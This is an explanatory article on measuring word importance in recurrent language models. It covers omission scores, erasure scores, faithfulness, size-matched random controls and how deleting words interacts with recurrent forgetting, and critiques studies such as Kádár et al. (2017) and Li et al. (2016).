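# Ablation and saliency methods for measuring word importance in recurrent language models

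## Recurrent language models and the meaning of importance

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one word at a time and predicts the next word at each step. Its only record of what it has read is a fixed-size vector, called the hidden state, which it updates with each word. Ablation and saliency methods estimate how much a word, or a part of the network, contributes to that state or to the prediction. In an ablation, a researcher removes or disables a word or part of the network and measures what changes. Saliency methods leave the input unchanged and calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of it.

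The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences around 1990. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, credit that work with showing that such networks learn number agreement and word categories from a prediction task. Most of the founding experiments on word importance were done between 2015 and 2021 and used LSTMs and GRUs. Transformers, which give each prediction direct access to every earlier word, then became the dominant design for language modelling. Since late 2023, recurrence has returned to large models, mainly through state-space models such as Mamba.

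### From word to prediction

The network first looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the word wherever it occurs. Each position in the list is an embedding dimension. For example, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studies an LSTM with 650 embedding dimensions, two layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A unit is one coordinate of a hidden state, so this model has 1,300 units. After each word, an output layer turns the top layer's state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

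After the text "the boys near the car", a competent model gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". To do so reliably, it has to retain the fact that the subject is plural while processing the singular noun "car". Researchers call this comparison the number agreement task. Training only adjusts the model's weights to make the words that actually follow in a large body of text more probable, without explicit instruction about subjects or verbs.

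### How the state changes with each word

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, gives each unit a memory cell c alongside its output h. For each new word the network computes a candidate value c̃, between −1 and 1, and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. All four depend on the word's embedding (in upper layers, on the output of the layer below) and on the previous output. The update is

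cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The new cell state equals the forget gate times the old cell state plus the input gate times the candidate. The output equals the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state, where tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. A unit can store a plural subject by opening its input gate at "boys", holding its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 through "near the car", and opening its output gate just before the verb. Small differences in the forget gate compound with each word. A gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 35% of the original content after ten words, and one that stays at 0.99 leaves about 90%.

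*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) compares the LSTM with the GRU (gated recurrent unit). The GRU has no separate cell, and a single update gate z controls both how much of the old state to keep and how much of the candidate state h̃ₜ to write, so that hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · h̃ₜ. A reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The GRU has no output gate, so the rest of the network always receives the whole state.

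State-space models arrive at a similar update from another direction, by treating the state as something that evolves in continuous time and advancing it in steps. In the design that Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in *Mamba*, the size of the step depends on the input. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update for the first two versions of Mamba as

hₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ · Bₜ · xₜ

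yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is one channel (one coordinate) of the input to the recurrence, hₜ is a short vector that serves as that channel's memory, and yₜ is the output. Bₜ controls how the input is written to memory, and Cₜ controls how the memory is read. Aₜ is negative, so exp(ΔₜAₜ) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate. The model computes the positive step size Δₜ from the current input, and Δₜ appears in both terms of the state update. With Aₜ = −1, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and writes the new input with weight 0.1, while a step of 2 keeps about 14% and writes with weight 2. A word with a large step therefore mostly overwrites the state, while a word with a small step barely changes it.

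Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, where each channel stores one number, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + gₜ · xₜ, where the gate g depends on the input. The GRU blends old and new information in the same way, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. The match is exact for the formula in Gu and Dao's paper, but the released code, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, uses the simpler write weight Δ shown above, which can exceed 1.

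Deleting an early word from an LSTM's input changes how the network gates every later word, because the gates depend on the previous output. In Mamba, Δ, B and C depend only on the current input to the recurrence, so word s contributes Δₛ · Bₛ · xₛ to the state at word t, multiplied by the forget factors of every word after s, up to t. This formula covers only a single layer, and it separates the words imperfectly even there, because the input to the recurrence already mixes in earlier words through the layers below and a short convolution.

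The natural unit of study also differs between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Mamba-1 computes a separate step size for each channel, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share one. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, list 5,120 channels per layer in a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters and 80 heads per layer in a Mamba-2 model of nearly the same size. Disabling one head in the Mamba-2 model therefore removes far more than disabling one channel in the Mamba-1 model.

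### Recurrent layers in current large models

A Transformer stores an entry for every earlier word in its attention cache, which grows with the text. A recurrent state does not grow, so long texts take less memory and computation, but it has to compress, and state-space models on their own are weak at copying or looking up exact items. Many developers now mix the two. Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models, places one layer of full attention after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. Its 397-billion-parameter version has 15 attention layers out of 60, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side within each block. In late November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*, from the research institute Ai2, announced five small open models with 80% Gated DeltaNet layers and 20% attention layers,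 plus 1,707 intermediate training checkpoints for others to study.

The mixture does not always help. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tried the Qwen recipe for Mellum 2, a model that runs inside code editors, and found every hybrid slower than pure attention on short texts. It attributes this to immature software and expects the gap to shrink.

Hybrid recurrent-attention models complicate the study of importance because a word can affect the output through either the recurrent state or the attention cache. If one route is disabled, the word can still act through the other.

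### What an importance score measures

An importance score is a claim about how much a word, dimension or unit affects some chosen quantity. To get one, a researcher has to change something or calculate what a change would do. Finding out what information the hidden state contains is not enough, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could read the tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, while the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

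The importance of "boys" in "the boys near the car" depends on how the researcher alters the word. Deleting it leaves "the near the car", which has no subject and probably never appeared in the network's training data. Replacing it with "boy" changes only the grammatical number. The deletion tests whether the model needs the subject, while the replacement tests whether it needs the plural, so the two may give different answers. The result also depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. Replacing "boys" with "boy" might barely change the final hidden state and still reverse the model's preference between "greet" and "greets".

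Every importance score depends on the choice of what to change, how to change it and what to measure. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 existing methods by similar choices, and also by how they combine separate effects into one number per feature.

A test of importance may change a whole word, a single embedding dimension or a unit inside the network. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) distinguishes asking why a model made a prediction, which concerns its inputs, from asking how, which concerns its internal mechanism. Word scores address the first question, and unit scores at least begin to address the second.

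A word or unit can be changed in several ways. Deleting a word shortens the sentence. Zeroing an embedding or a unit keeps the length but may insert a value the network never encountered, so some researchers instead set a unit to its average or substitute a real alternative. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of six decision models, found that replacing words with a mask placeholder weakened the measured effect of the top-ranked words, because the placeholder was itself unfamiliar to the models. In the same audit, scoring whole words instead of the word fragments that current models read made a difference of at most 0.03. The gradient measures the smallest change, giving the rate at which the output responds to a tiny shift in an embedding. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that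 people usually want to know about removal, and that a gradient predicts the effect of removal only if the model behaves almost linearly over the whole distance.

Importance can be measured by the effect on the hidden state, the probability of an output, or accuracy on a task. The omission score, for example, compares a sentence's final hidden states with and without one word. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about what is important. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 on a context, then discarded either the recurrent state or the attention cache before posing a question. When the models had to look up exact items from the context, accuracy was zero with the recurrent state alone and 64–98% of normal with the attention cache alone. When they had to follow an instruction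 to answer in a given language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of normal accuracy, while the attention cache alone preserved about 1%.

Discarding either the attention cache or the recurrent state puts the model in a condition that never arises in normal use, and Afendulev and colleagues concede that this could explain part of the collapse. They therefore also paired the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its value from the text that supplied the cache and its language from the text that supplied the state, so the abnormal condition is a poor explanation for the split.

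How to combine effects matters because language is redundant. In "these boys", both words mark the plural, so deleting either one may change little, and a researcher who deletes one word at a time would score both near zero. Shapley values, a tool from game theory, average a word's effect over many combinations of present and absent words, which takes much more computation. In the audit of decision models, they clearly outperformed one-at-a-time removal at finding the words that drove decisions.

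Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method for scoring inputs makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why it is a mistake to settle disagreements between scores by choosing the one that looks right. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. A score that singles out "boys" as the reason a model favours "greet" looks right to anyone who knows English grammar. But the model could favour "greet" merely because plural verb forms are more common, in which case the score would be plausible but unfaithful.

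Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They recommend judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs.

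Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into two testable conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the score predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output responds to the change in question. Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered state. Ordinary language models tend to fail on validity because their training text rarely has words missing at random. Networks trained with dropout are a partial exception for changes to units, since dropout zeroes random units during training. Madsen and colleagues train their own model on masked text so that validity holds by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier warning that claims of built-in interpretability need to be verified still applies.

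A score defined as the effect of deleting a word will always match the effect of deleting that word, so this agreement is not evidence that the score is good. The score has to be tested on whether it predicts something further, such as the effect of deleting several words together. All such tests are proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

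### The size-matched random control

Disabling enough of any network lowers its performance, whatever the disabled parts were doing. Suppose a researcher ablates fifty units suspected of being important, and accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. That drop means little without a comparison to ablating fifty random units. If ablating the random units also lowers accuracy by 25 points, the result doesn't show that the chosen units matter more than others. This comparison is called a size-matched random control, and it works best with many random draws, which show how much the damage varies by chance.

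Jiang and Zhang build the control into their results by subtracting the average damage caused by disabling random sets of channels of the same size. In a Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters, they silenced a set of channels that respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text by fixing the channels' gates at zero. Loss on the first eight tokens after the marker rose by 3.76 nats more than it did for random channels, so the probability of the correct token was roughly 43 times lower, on a geometric average. When they fixed the same gates at one, the excess was 26.62 nats. The control rules out generic damage as the explanation in both cases, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one disables the channels.

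A single unit's importance can be judged by comparing the effect of ablating it with the effects of ablating the network's other units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) ablated each of an LSTM's 1,300 units in turn and counted a unit as significant only if the drop in performance exceeded the average drop across all units by more than three standard deviations.

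## Omitting a word and comparing sentence representations

Unlike unit ablation, which alters the network, the omission score is computed by removing a word from the sentence. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) introduced the score in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks* and used it to find out whether networks trained for different tasks depend on different words.

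### Four networks trained on image captions

For the comparison, Kádár and colleagues needed networks that differed in little besides their task. They started from Imaginet, a model they had introduced in 2015, in which two GRUs share one set of word embeddings and read the same caption word by word. The first GRU, here called the image network, predicts a vector describing the captioned photograph, and does so only after the last word. The target vector comes from an existing image-recognition network. The second GRU, the paired language model, predicts the next word at every step. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, with weight 0.9 on the image and 0.1 on the words.

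The image task can influence the paired language model through the shared embeddings, so Kádár and colleagues also trained a standalone GRU language model on text alone. Their fourth network, the sum model, predicts images but has no recurrence. It adds up the word embeddings, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation. It serves as a baseline, because an effect of position or grammar that also appears in the sum model cannot come from sensitivity to word order.

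All four networks learned from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions. The analysis used the captions of 5,000 other photographs from the same collection, about 260,000 words in total. Captions are a narrow kind of text. They describe visible things and tend to name the main object early, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah".

### The omission score

For word i of sentence S, the score is

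omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without word i))

where h is the hidden state after the network has read the symbol that marks the end of the sentence. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A score of 0 therefore means that deleting the word left the direction of the state unchanged, and higher scores mean a larger turn. Scoring a ten-word caption takes eleven runs of the network and no gradients.

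Kádár and colleagues illustrate the score with the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the image network, "baby" and "bed" had high scores and "laptop" a slightly raised one. Scores varied less from word to word in the two language models, and less in the paired model than in the standalone one. They also retrieved the photograph closest to the image network's prediction, which showed a baby sitting on a bed with a laptop for the full caption, but a grown man lying on a bed when "baby" was omitted. In another example, from the study's preprint (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016), deleting "pizza" changed the retrieved photograph from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes.

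The retrieved photographs matter because they connect a change in the hidden state to a change in the network's output. But they cover only two captions, so they don't show how often omitting a high-scoring word changes the photograph retrieved.

### Content words, function words and grammatical roles

Over the whole set of captions, the image network had high scores for nouns, lower ones for adjectives, lower still for verbs, and low scores for function words such as "a" and "on". The language models' scores were much more even across word classes. The paired language model was more sensitive than the image network to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. This difference fits the two tasks, because the word "a" gives almost no information about a photograph but makes a noun or an adjective likely as the next word.

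Kádár and colleagues take this fit with expectations as support for their method, but plausibility alone cannot establish that the scores are faithful. The contrast between the networks is better evidence. Both GRUs in Imaginet read the same captions through the same embeddings, so the difference in their scores must come from what each learned to predict.

The high function-word scores are harder to interpret. Deleting "a" from "sits on a bed" leaves "sits on bed", which is ungrammatical, and a network trained to predict the next word may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the loss of "a". The omission score cannot separate these two effects. An image network is probably less sensitive to the broken grammar.

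The low scores for verbs were surprising, since understanding a scene seems to require knowing what is happening in it. Kádár and colleagues suspect that predicting images is a poor way to learn about verbs.

Kádár and colleagues also examined whether the same word has a different effect in different grammatical roles. Seven nouns, including "baby", "dog" and "zebra", had large scores in the image network when they were the subject or the head of the whole caption. Their scores were small when they were the second item in a pair joined by "and", as with "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". The researchers suggest that the second item shares its contribution with the first, which is often the more important of the two.

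These seven nouns show the effect at its strongest, because Kádár and colleagues picked the words for which grammatical role most improved predictions of the score. Role is also correlated with position, since subjects usually come early in a caption.

### How much position and grammar explain

To separate these influences, Kádár and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict a word's omission score from its identity, position and grammatical role. Position had seven values: first, second, third, middle, third from last, second from last and last. They fitted the regressions on 100,000 words and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that each regression explained, where 1 is perfect prediction.

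| Network | Word only | Word and position | Word and role | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum model | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Standalone language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Paired language model | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Image network | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |

In the standalone language model, the identity of the deleted word explains about a third of the variation (0.358), and adding the word's position raises this to 0.586. The rise is larger in the paired language model, but only 0.016 in the image network. A word's position therefore matters a great deal for the final state of a language model, but adds very little beyond the word's identity in the image network.

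The evidence for grammatical role is weaker. With word and position already in the regression, adding role raises the image network's figure by 0.017. Kádár and colleagues call this sizeable and conclude that the network's scores depend on grammatical function. But adding role also raises the figure by 0.015 for the standalone language model and by 0.009 for the sum model, which has no access to word order. They attribute the sum model's gain to words absent from the data used to fit the regression. Whatever its cause, the same effect could account for about half of the image network's gain. The seven nouns illustrate the influence of grammatical role convincingly, but it is small across the vocabulary.

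Even in the sum model, word identity accounts for only 0.654 of the variation, because a word's score depends on which other words are in the sum and how many there are. Removing a word from a six-word caption will usually change the direction of the sum more than removing the same word from a fifteen-word caption, and the regressions do not include caption length. Kádár and colleagues suggest that the image network's scores are the hardest to predict because it encodes further structure, but some of the unexplained variation may simply reflect the other words in each caption.

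In a separate analysis of individual units, Kádár and colleagues sorted each unit's values into twenty equally filled bins. They calculated the mutual information between the bin and the recent context, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The context was a sequence of one to three words or one to three grammatical labels. They then divided the typical mutual information for the paired language model by that for the image network. This ratio was much higher for grammatical labels than for words, which suggests that the language model's units follow syntactic patterns more closely. One unit in the standalone language model had high values after "people preparing", "gets ready" and "woman preparing". This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the network's predictions depend on the unit.

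### Why final-state scores favour recent words

The regressions show that position matters. In both language models, the coefficients were negative for all positions up to the third from last, so words near the end tended to score higher than the same words earlier in the sentence.

Forget factors compound, which weakens early words unless the gates preserve them. The training task also favors recent words, because a language model's state only has to support predictions about what comes next, and recent words usually matter most for that. In "the boys near the car greet the dog", the plural "boys" is of little use for prediction after the verb. By the end of the sentence the state may retain almost nothing of "boys", so its omission score would be low even though it controlled an earlier prediction. A researcher interested in the verb would do better to compare the states just before it.

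The image network's results suggest that the task matters more than the architecture, at least over the length of a caption. This network is also a GRU, but it makes its only prediction at the end of the caption, so it has to retain everything relevant until then. Its coefficients were highest for words at the beginning, with a smaller rise at the last position that Kádár and colleagues interpret as a slight recency effect. They attribute the early peak to the tendency of captions to name the main object first. The network could have learned to favor early positions, or it could respond to important nouns wherever they appear, and the regressions only partly separate these explanations.

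In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), Lee, Goel and Ramchandran used a control that helps with this problem. They studied Transformers that turn a document into a single vector. They deleted sentences from different places and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, much as the omission score does for words. Deleting half of the sentences from the beginning gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than deleting half from the end. They then shuffled the sentences, so that position was no longer correlated with importance, and used regression to estimate each sentence's weight in the document vector. The sentence in first position still had the highest weight, so the bias came from the models. Lee and colleagues suspect that it results from cutting off the ends of long documents during training.

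The direction of the bias depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same bias towards the beginning in many embedding models. In one test of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the vector for a full text had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the vector for its opening segment and 0.73 with the vector for its final segment. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence of the opposite bias, towards words near the end, in Transformers that read from left to right and take the vector from the last token.

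Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that in state-space models, which are recurrent, an input's influence within a layer, measured by gradients, shrinks at least exponentially with distance. In an experiment closer to an omission test, they trained several networks to classify images presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, with the answer read off after the last pixel, and then replaced some pixels with noise. Corrupting the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, where chance is 10%, while corrupting the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A Transformer on the same task lost more accuracy when the beginning was corrupted than when the end was.

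With text rather than pixels, a recurrent model can favour early items as well as recent ones. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba, a model with 7 billion parameters, lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and tested its recall of one of them. Recall was best for the first and last statements and worst in the middle. They traced the advantage of the first statement to a small set of channels with very slow decay. Blocking those channels' memory at the first statement sharply reduced recall of it, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. A recurrent state can therefore hold an early item well if some channels keep it, so a general tendency towards recent words does not show how important any particular early word is.

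### What deletion does inside a recurrence

Deleting a word removes its contribution and also moves every earlier word one step closer to the end. The second effect is easy to overlook. Suppose a network has a single unit with the update

new state = 0.5 × old state + input

and reads three words whose inputs are 1, 2 and 1. Starting from zero, the state is 1 after the first word, 2.5 after the second and 2.25 after the third. The first word has been halved twice and contributes 0.25 to the final state. The second has been halved once and contributes 1, and the third also contributes 1.

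Setting a word's input to zero removes exactly its contribution, because the other words stay where they are. Deleting it gives different numbers.

| Word | Input | Fall in final state if zeroed | Fall in final state if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

Deleting the third word leaves the inputs 1 and 2, which give a final state of 2.5. The state rises even though the deleted word made a positive contribution, because the second word is now last and the network no longer halves it. At this rate of forgetting, a deletion doubles the contribution of every earlier word. The fall in the final state is therefore the deleted word's own contribution minus the combined contribution of all the words before it. The first word has no words before it, so zeroing it and deleting it give the same result.

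The shift is smaller when the network forgets more slowly. If each step keeps 90% of the old state, deleting a word raises the contributions of earlier words by about 11% instead of doubling them. But with slower forgetting, more earlier words remain in the state to be rescaled.

In a gated network, deleting a word also removes the forgetting that it caused. If a word causes a Mamba channel to keep only 14% of its old state, deleting that word would make the surviving contribution of every earlier word in that channel roughly seven times as large. A word that adds little useful information but clears the memory, as a full stop might, could therefore have a high omission score. The score combines this effect on the state with the effect of adding information.

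Cosine similarity misses part of the shift because it ignores changes in the state vector's length. If every unit forgot at the same rate and nothing followed the deleted word, the deletion would lengthen what remained of the state without changing its direction. In practice, the direction also changes because units forget at different rates and at least the end-of-sentence symbol follows every word.

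### What cosine similarity leaves out

In the three-word example, every omission score is zero. With only one unit, the state is a single positive number before and after each omission, and the cosine of two positive numbers is always 1. The example is extreme, but cosine ignores vector length in larger networks too. How much this matters depends on the task.

The length of the final state does not matter for the image network. The network multiplies this state by a matrix to get its prediction, and the training error depends on the cosine between that prediction and the correct image vector. Doubling the state doubles the prediction but doesn't change its direction, so the error stays the same. In a language model, length affects the prediction. Doubling the state doubles the output layer's score for every possible next word. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of their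 combined probability. At 4 and 2, it gets 88%. The model has become noticeably more confident, but the omission score is still zero because the state's direction hasn't changed.

The size of a change in direction can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. In a state with two units, for example, the sign of the second might decide between "greet" and "greets". Moving the state from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1) then reverses the choice but gives an omission score of only 0.02, while moving it from (1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1) gives a score of 0.23 without changing the choice. The cosine weighs all directions equally, but the output layer may depend much more on some than on others. Erasure avoids this problem by measuring the change in the output directly.

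Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, propose a score that does take length into account. It multiplies the change in angle by the relative change in length and by a third term calculated dimension by dimension. Because the terms are multiplied, a word that turns the vector without changing its length scores zero. A bigger problem is that the vector is a sum of GloVe embeddings, which are fixed word vectors from 2014. The method is meant to help explain how large language models process prompts, but it never runs one. The scores therefore don't depend on which model will process the prompt or on the order of the words. In effect, the method applies an omission score to something like the sum model that Kádár and colleagues used as a baseline.

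A more basic problem with state-space models is that their final states can be nearly identical even for unrelated sentences. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) compared the final recurrent states of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters across unrelated sentences, on topics from cats to quantum mechanics, and found an average cosine of 0.9999. Replacing the entire sentence therefore typically produces a score (one minus the cosine) of only 0.0001, so the score for deleting one word will be very close to zero.

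The states still contain some information about the sentence. A small classifier trained on the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, though it gave every sentence the same label on a test of grammatical acceptability. This information evidently lies in very small differences around a large shared component, and the cosine mostly reflects the shared component. Subtracting the average state before comparing might make the differences easier to detect. Wagh and Singh also averaged the 16 numbers in each channel's memory into one before comparing, which could have removed some of the differences.

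Using the model's outputs instead of its state is another possible remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. When the outputs were averaged over the words of each sentence, the mean cosine among ten unrelated sentences was 0.453, but it was back up to 0.997 on 1,500 pairs from a standard similarity benchmark. Anyone who applies the omission score to a new model should first check how similar the representations of unrelated sentences are.

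Additional training could also make the cosine meaningful. Grantner, Sallinger and Flechl (2026), in *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models*, fine-tuned Mamba-2 models to represent a text by the final layer's output at an end-of-sequence token, which is close to the 2017 set-up. Their training raises the cosine between matching texts and lowers it between mismatched ones, so the cosine is trained to reflect whether two texts match. The largest of these models scored 65.2 on an English benchmark, against 67.3 for a comparable Transformer, and scored slightly higher than the Transformer on a multilingual one. Omission scores should be easier to interpret with these embeddings than with a raw recurrent state, though they would describe the fine-tuned embedder and not the original language model.

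### Later uses and human judgements

*Parameter-free Sentence Embedding via Orthogonal Basis* (2018) also compares a sentence with and without a word, but does so to test a method for building sentence vectors. Dropping "The" from "The student is reading a physics book" gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. The paper assumes that "the" is unimportant and judges the vectors by whether they reflect this, whereas Kádár and colleagues took the vectors as given and used them to find out which words were important.

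*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) uses a similar score to estimate when a large language model's answer is likely to be wrong. Its relevance score for a token is one minus the similarity between the text with the token and the text without it. The method then gives more weight to the model's uncertainty about relevant tokens. A separate model trained to compare sentences computes the similarity, so the score reflects the meaning of the text rather than the internal state of the model that wrote it.

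The practical gain from the token scores was small. The paper measures how often a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Weighting by token relevance raised the average across four chat models and two sets of questions from 0.675 to 0.678. Also comparing whole answers with one another raised it to 0.724.

The omission rate in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) is different from an omission score. Hossain, Logan and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a text from Mamba's final state, and defined a token's omission rate as the share of its occurrences missing from the reconstruction. Numbers were lost most often, at 50.8% in a model with 130 million parameters and 22.7% in one with 1.4 billion, and determiners such as "the" were lost least. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the second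 network may have caused some of the losses. An omission rate measures whether a word can be recovered from the state, while an omission score measures how far the state moves when the word is left out. A very predictable "the" could be easy to reconstruct even if leaving it out barely changes the state.

Kádár and colleagues ended by proposing to collect human ratings of word importance and compare them with omission scores from various models. Such comparisons are hard to find for recurrent language models, but related work suggests what to expect. *InsBERT* (Osuský, Javorský and Bojar, 2024) defines a word's importance as how much information a text would lose without it, which is close to what an omission score is meant to measure. Three annotators each picked and ranked up to a tenth of the words in 50 short texts. Their agreement on which words to pick was moderate, at 0.39 on a scale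 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for jokes, at 0.57, and lowest for literature, at 0.26. With this much disagreement between annotators, no score can closely match all of them.

*Using BERT Embeddings to Model Word Importance in Conversational Transcripts* (2022) compared human ratings with a cruder score, the average of the numbers in each word's embedding. This score correlated with the ratings at 0.41 using embeddings from BERT, a Transformer, and at 0.30 using the older word2vec embeddings. A standard score based on word frequency correlated at 0.25.

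People's ratings of which words carry the meaning of a text would probably agree better with the image network's scores, which are higher for nouns, than with the language model's more even scores. This would not be evidence that the language model's scores are wrong, because people seldom choose words like "a" or "on", but both are useful for predicting the next word.

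## Erasing words and measuring the change in the output

A word's erasure score is the change in a network's output, rather than in its hidden state, when the word is removed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, embedding dimensions and hidden units. They tested word erasure on networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews.

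### Word scores in three sentiment networks

Li and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network without gates, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions and combines the results. They trained all three on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences labeled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The bidirectional LSTM classified 52.6% of test sentences correctly, the LSTM 50.1%, and the plain network 45.3%.

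Their score starts from the loss S = −log P, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The printed formula for the importance of a word is the average, over the sentences that contain it, of

(S − S′) / S

where S′ is the loss after erasing the word. Taken literally, this formula gives helpful words negative scores, because erasing a helpful word raises the loss. The tables in the paper give helpful words positive scores, so they must use the opposite sign, (S′ − S) / S. A score of 2 in the tables then means that the loss tripled.

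The paper is also unclear about what happens to an erased word. Li and colleagues erase a dimension by setting it to zero, but they describe erasing a word only as removing or deleting it. In a recurrent network, deleting a word from the sequence and zeroing its embedding can give different scores.

| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
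| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words than the LSTM, which is more sensitive than the plain network. They suggest that gates help a network focus on such words. Most of the words they list fit this pattern, though "hated" and "love" don't quite fit.

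### How the formula inflates scores

Dividing by the original loss makes the score depend heavily on how confident the network was before the erasure. Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.010 to 0.693, for a score of about 68. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the loss from 0.357 to 0.693, for a score of about 0.94. The first rise in loss is about twice the second, but its score is about 72 times as high.

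This could account for much of the gap between the architectures. In an invented example, erasing a word lowers one network's probability from 0.99 to 0.35 and another's from 0.70 to 0.22. The first network gets a score of about 103, close to the bidirectional LSTM's score for "masterpiece", and the second gets about 3.2, close to the plain network's. Yet the loss rises slightly more in the second network, by 1.16 compared with 1.04. The more accurate networks tested may well have been the more confident ones.

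Averaging makes the problem worse for rare words. If erasing a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.5, the word scores about 692, so one very confident sentence can dominate its average. Strongly evaluative words fill the top ranks in the tables for all three networks, which is good evidence that the networks depend on them. The evidence that gates increase this dependence is weak. Comparing the rise in loss without dividing it by the original loss would have been fairer.

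### Words whose removal helps

Some words have negative scores, meaning that the network does better without them. The loss cannot fall below zero, so no score can be lower than −1, while positive scores have no upper limit. A score of −0.90 means that erasing the word reduced the loss by 90%. If the network had given the correct label a probability of 10%, erasing the word would raise it to 79%.

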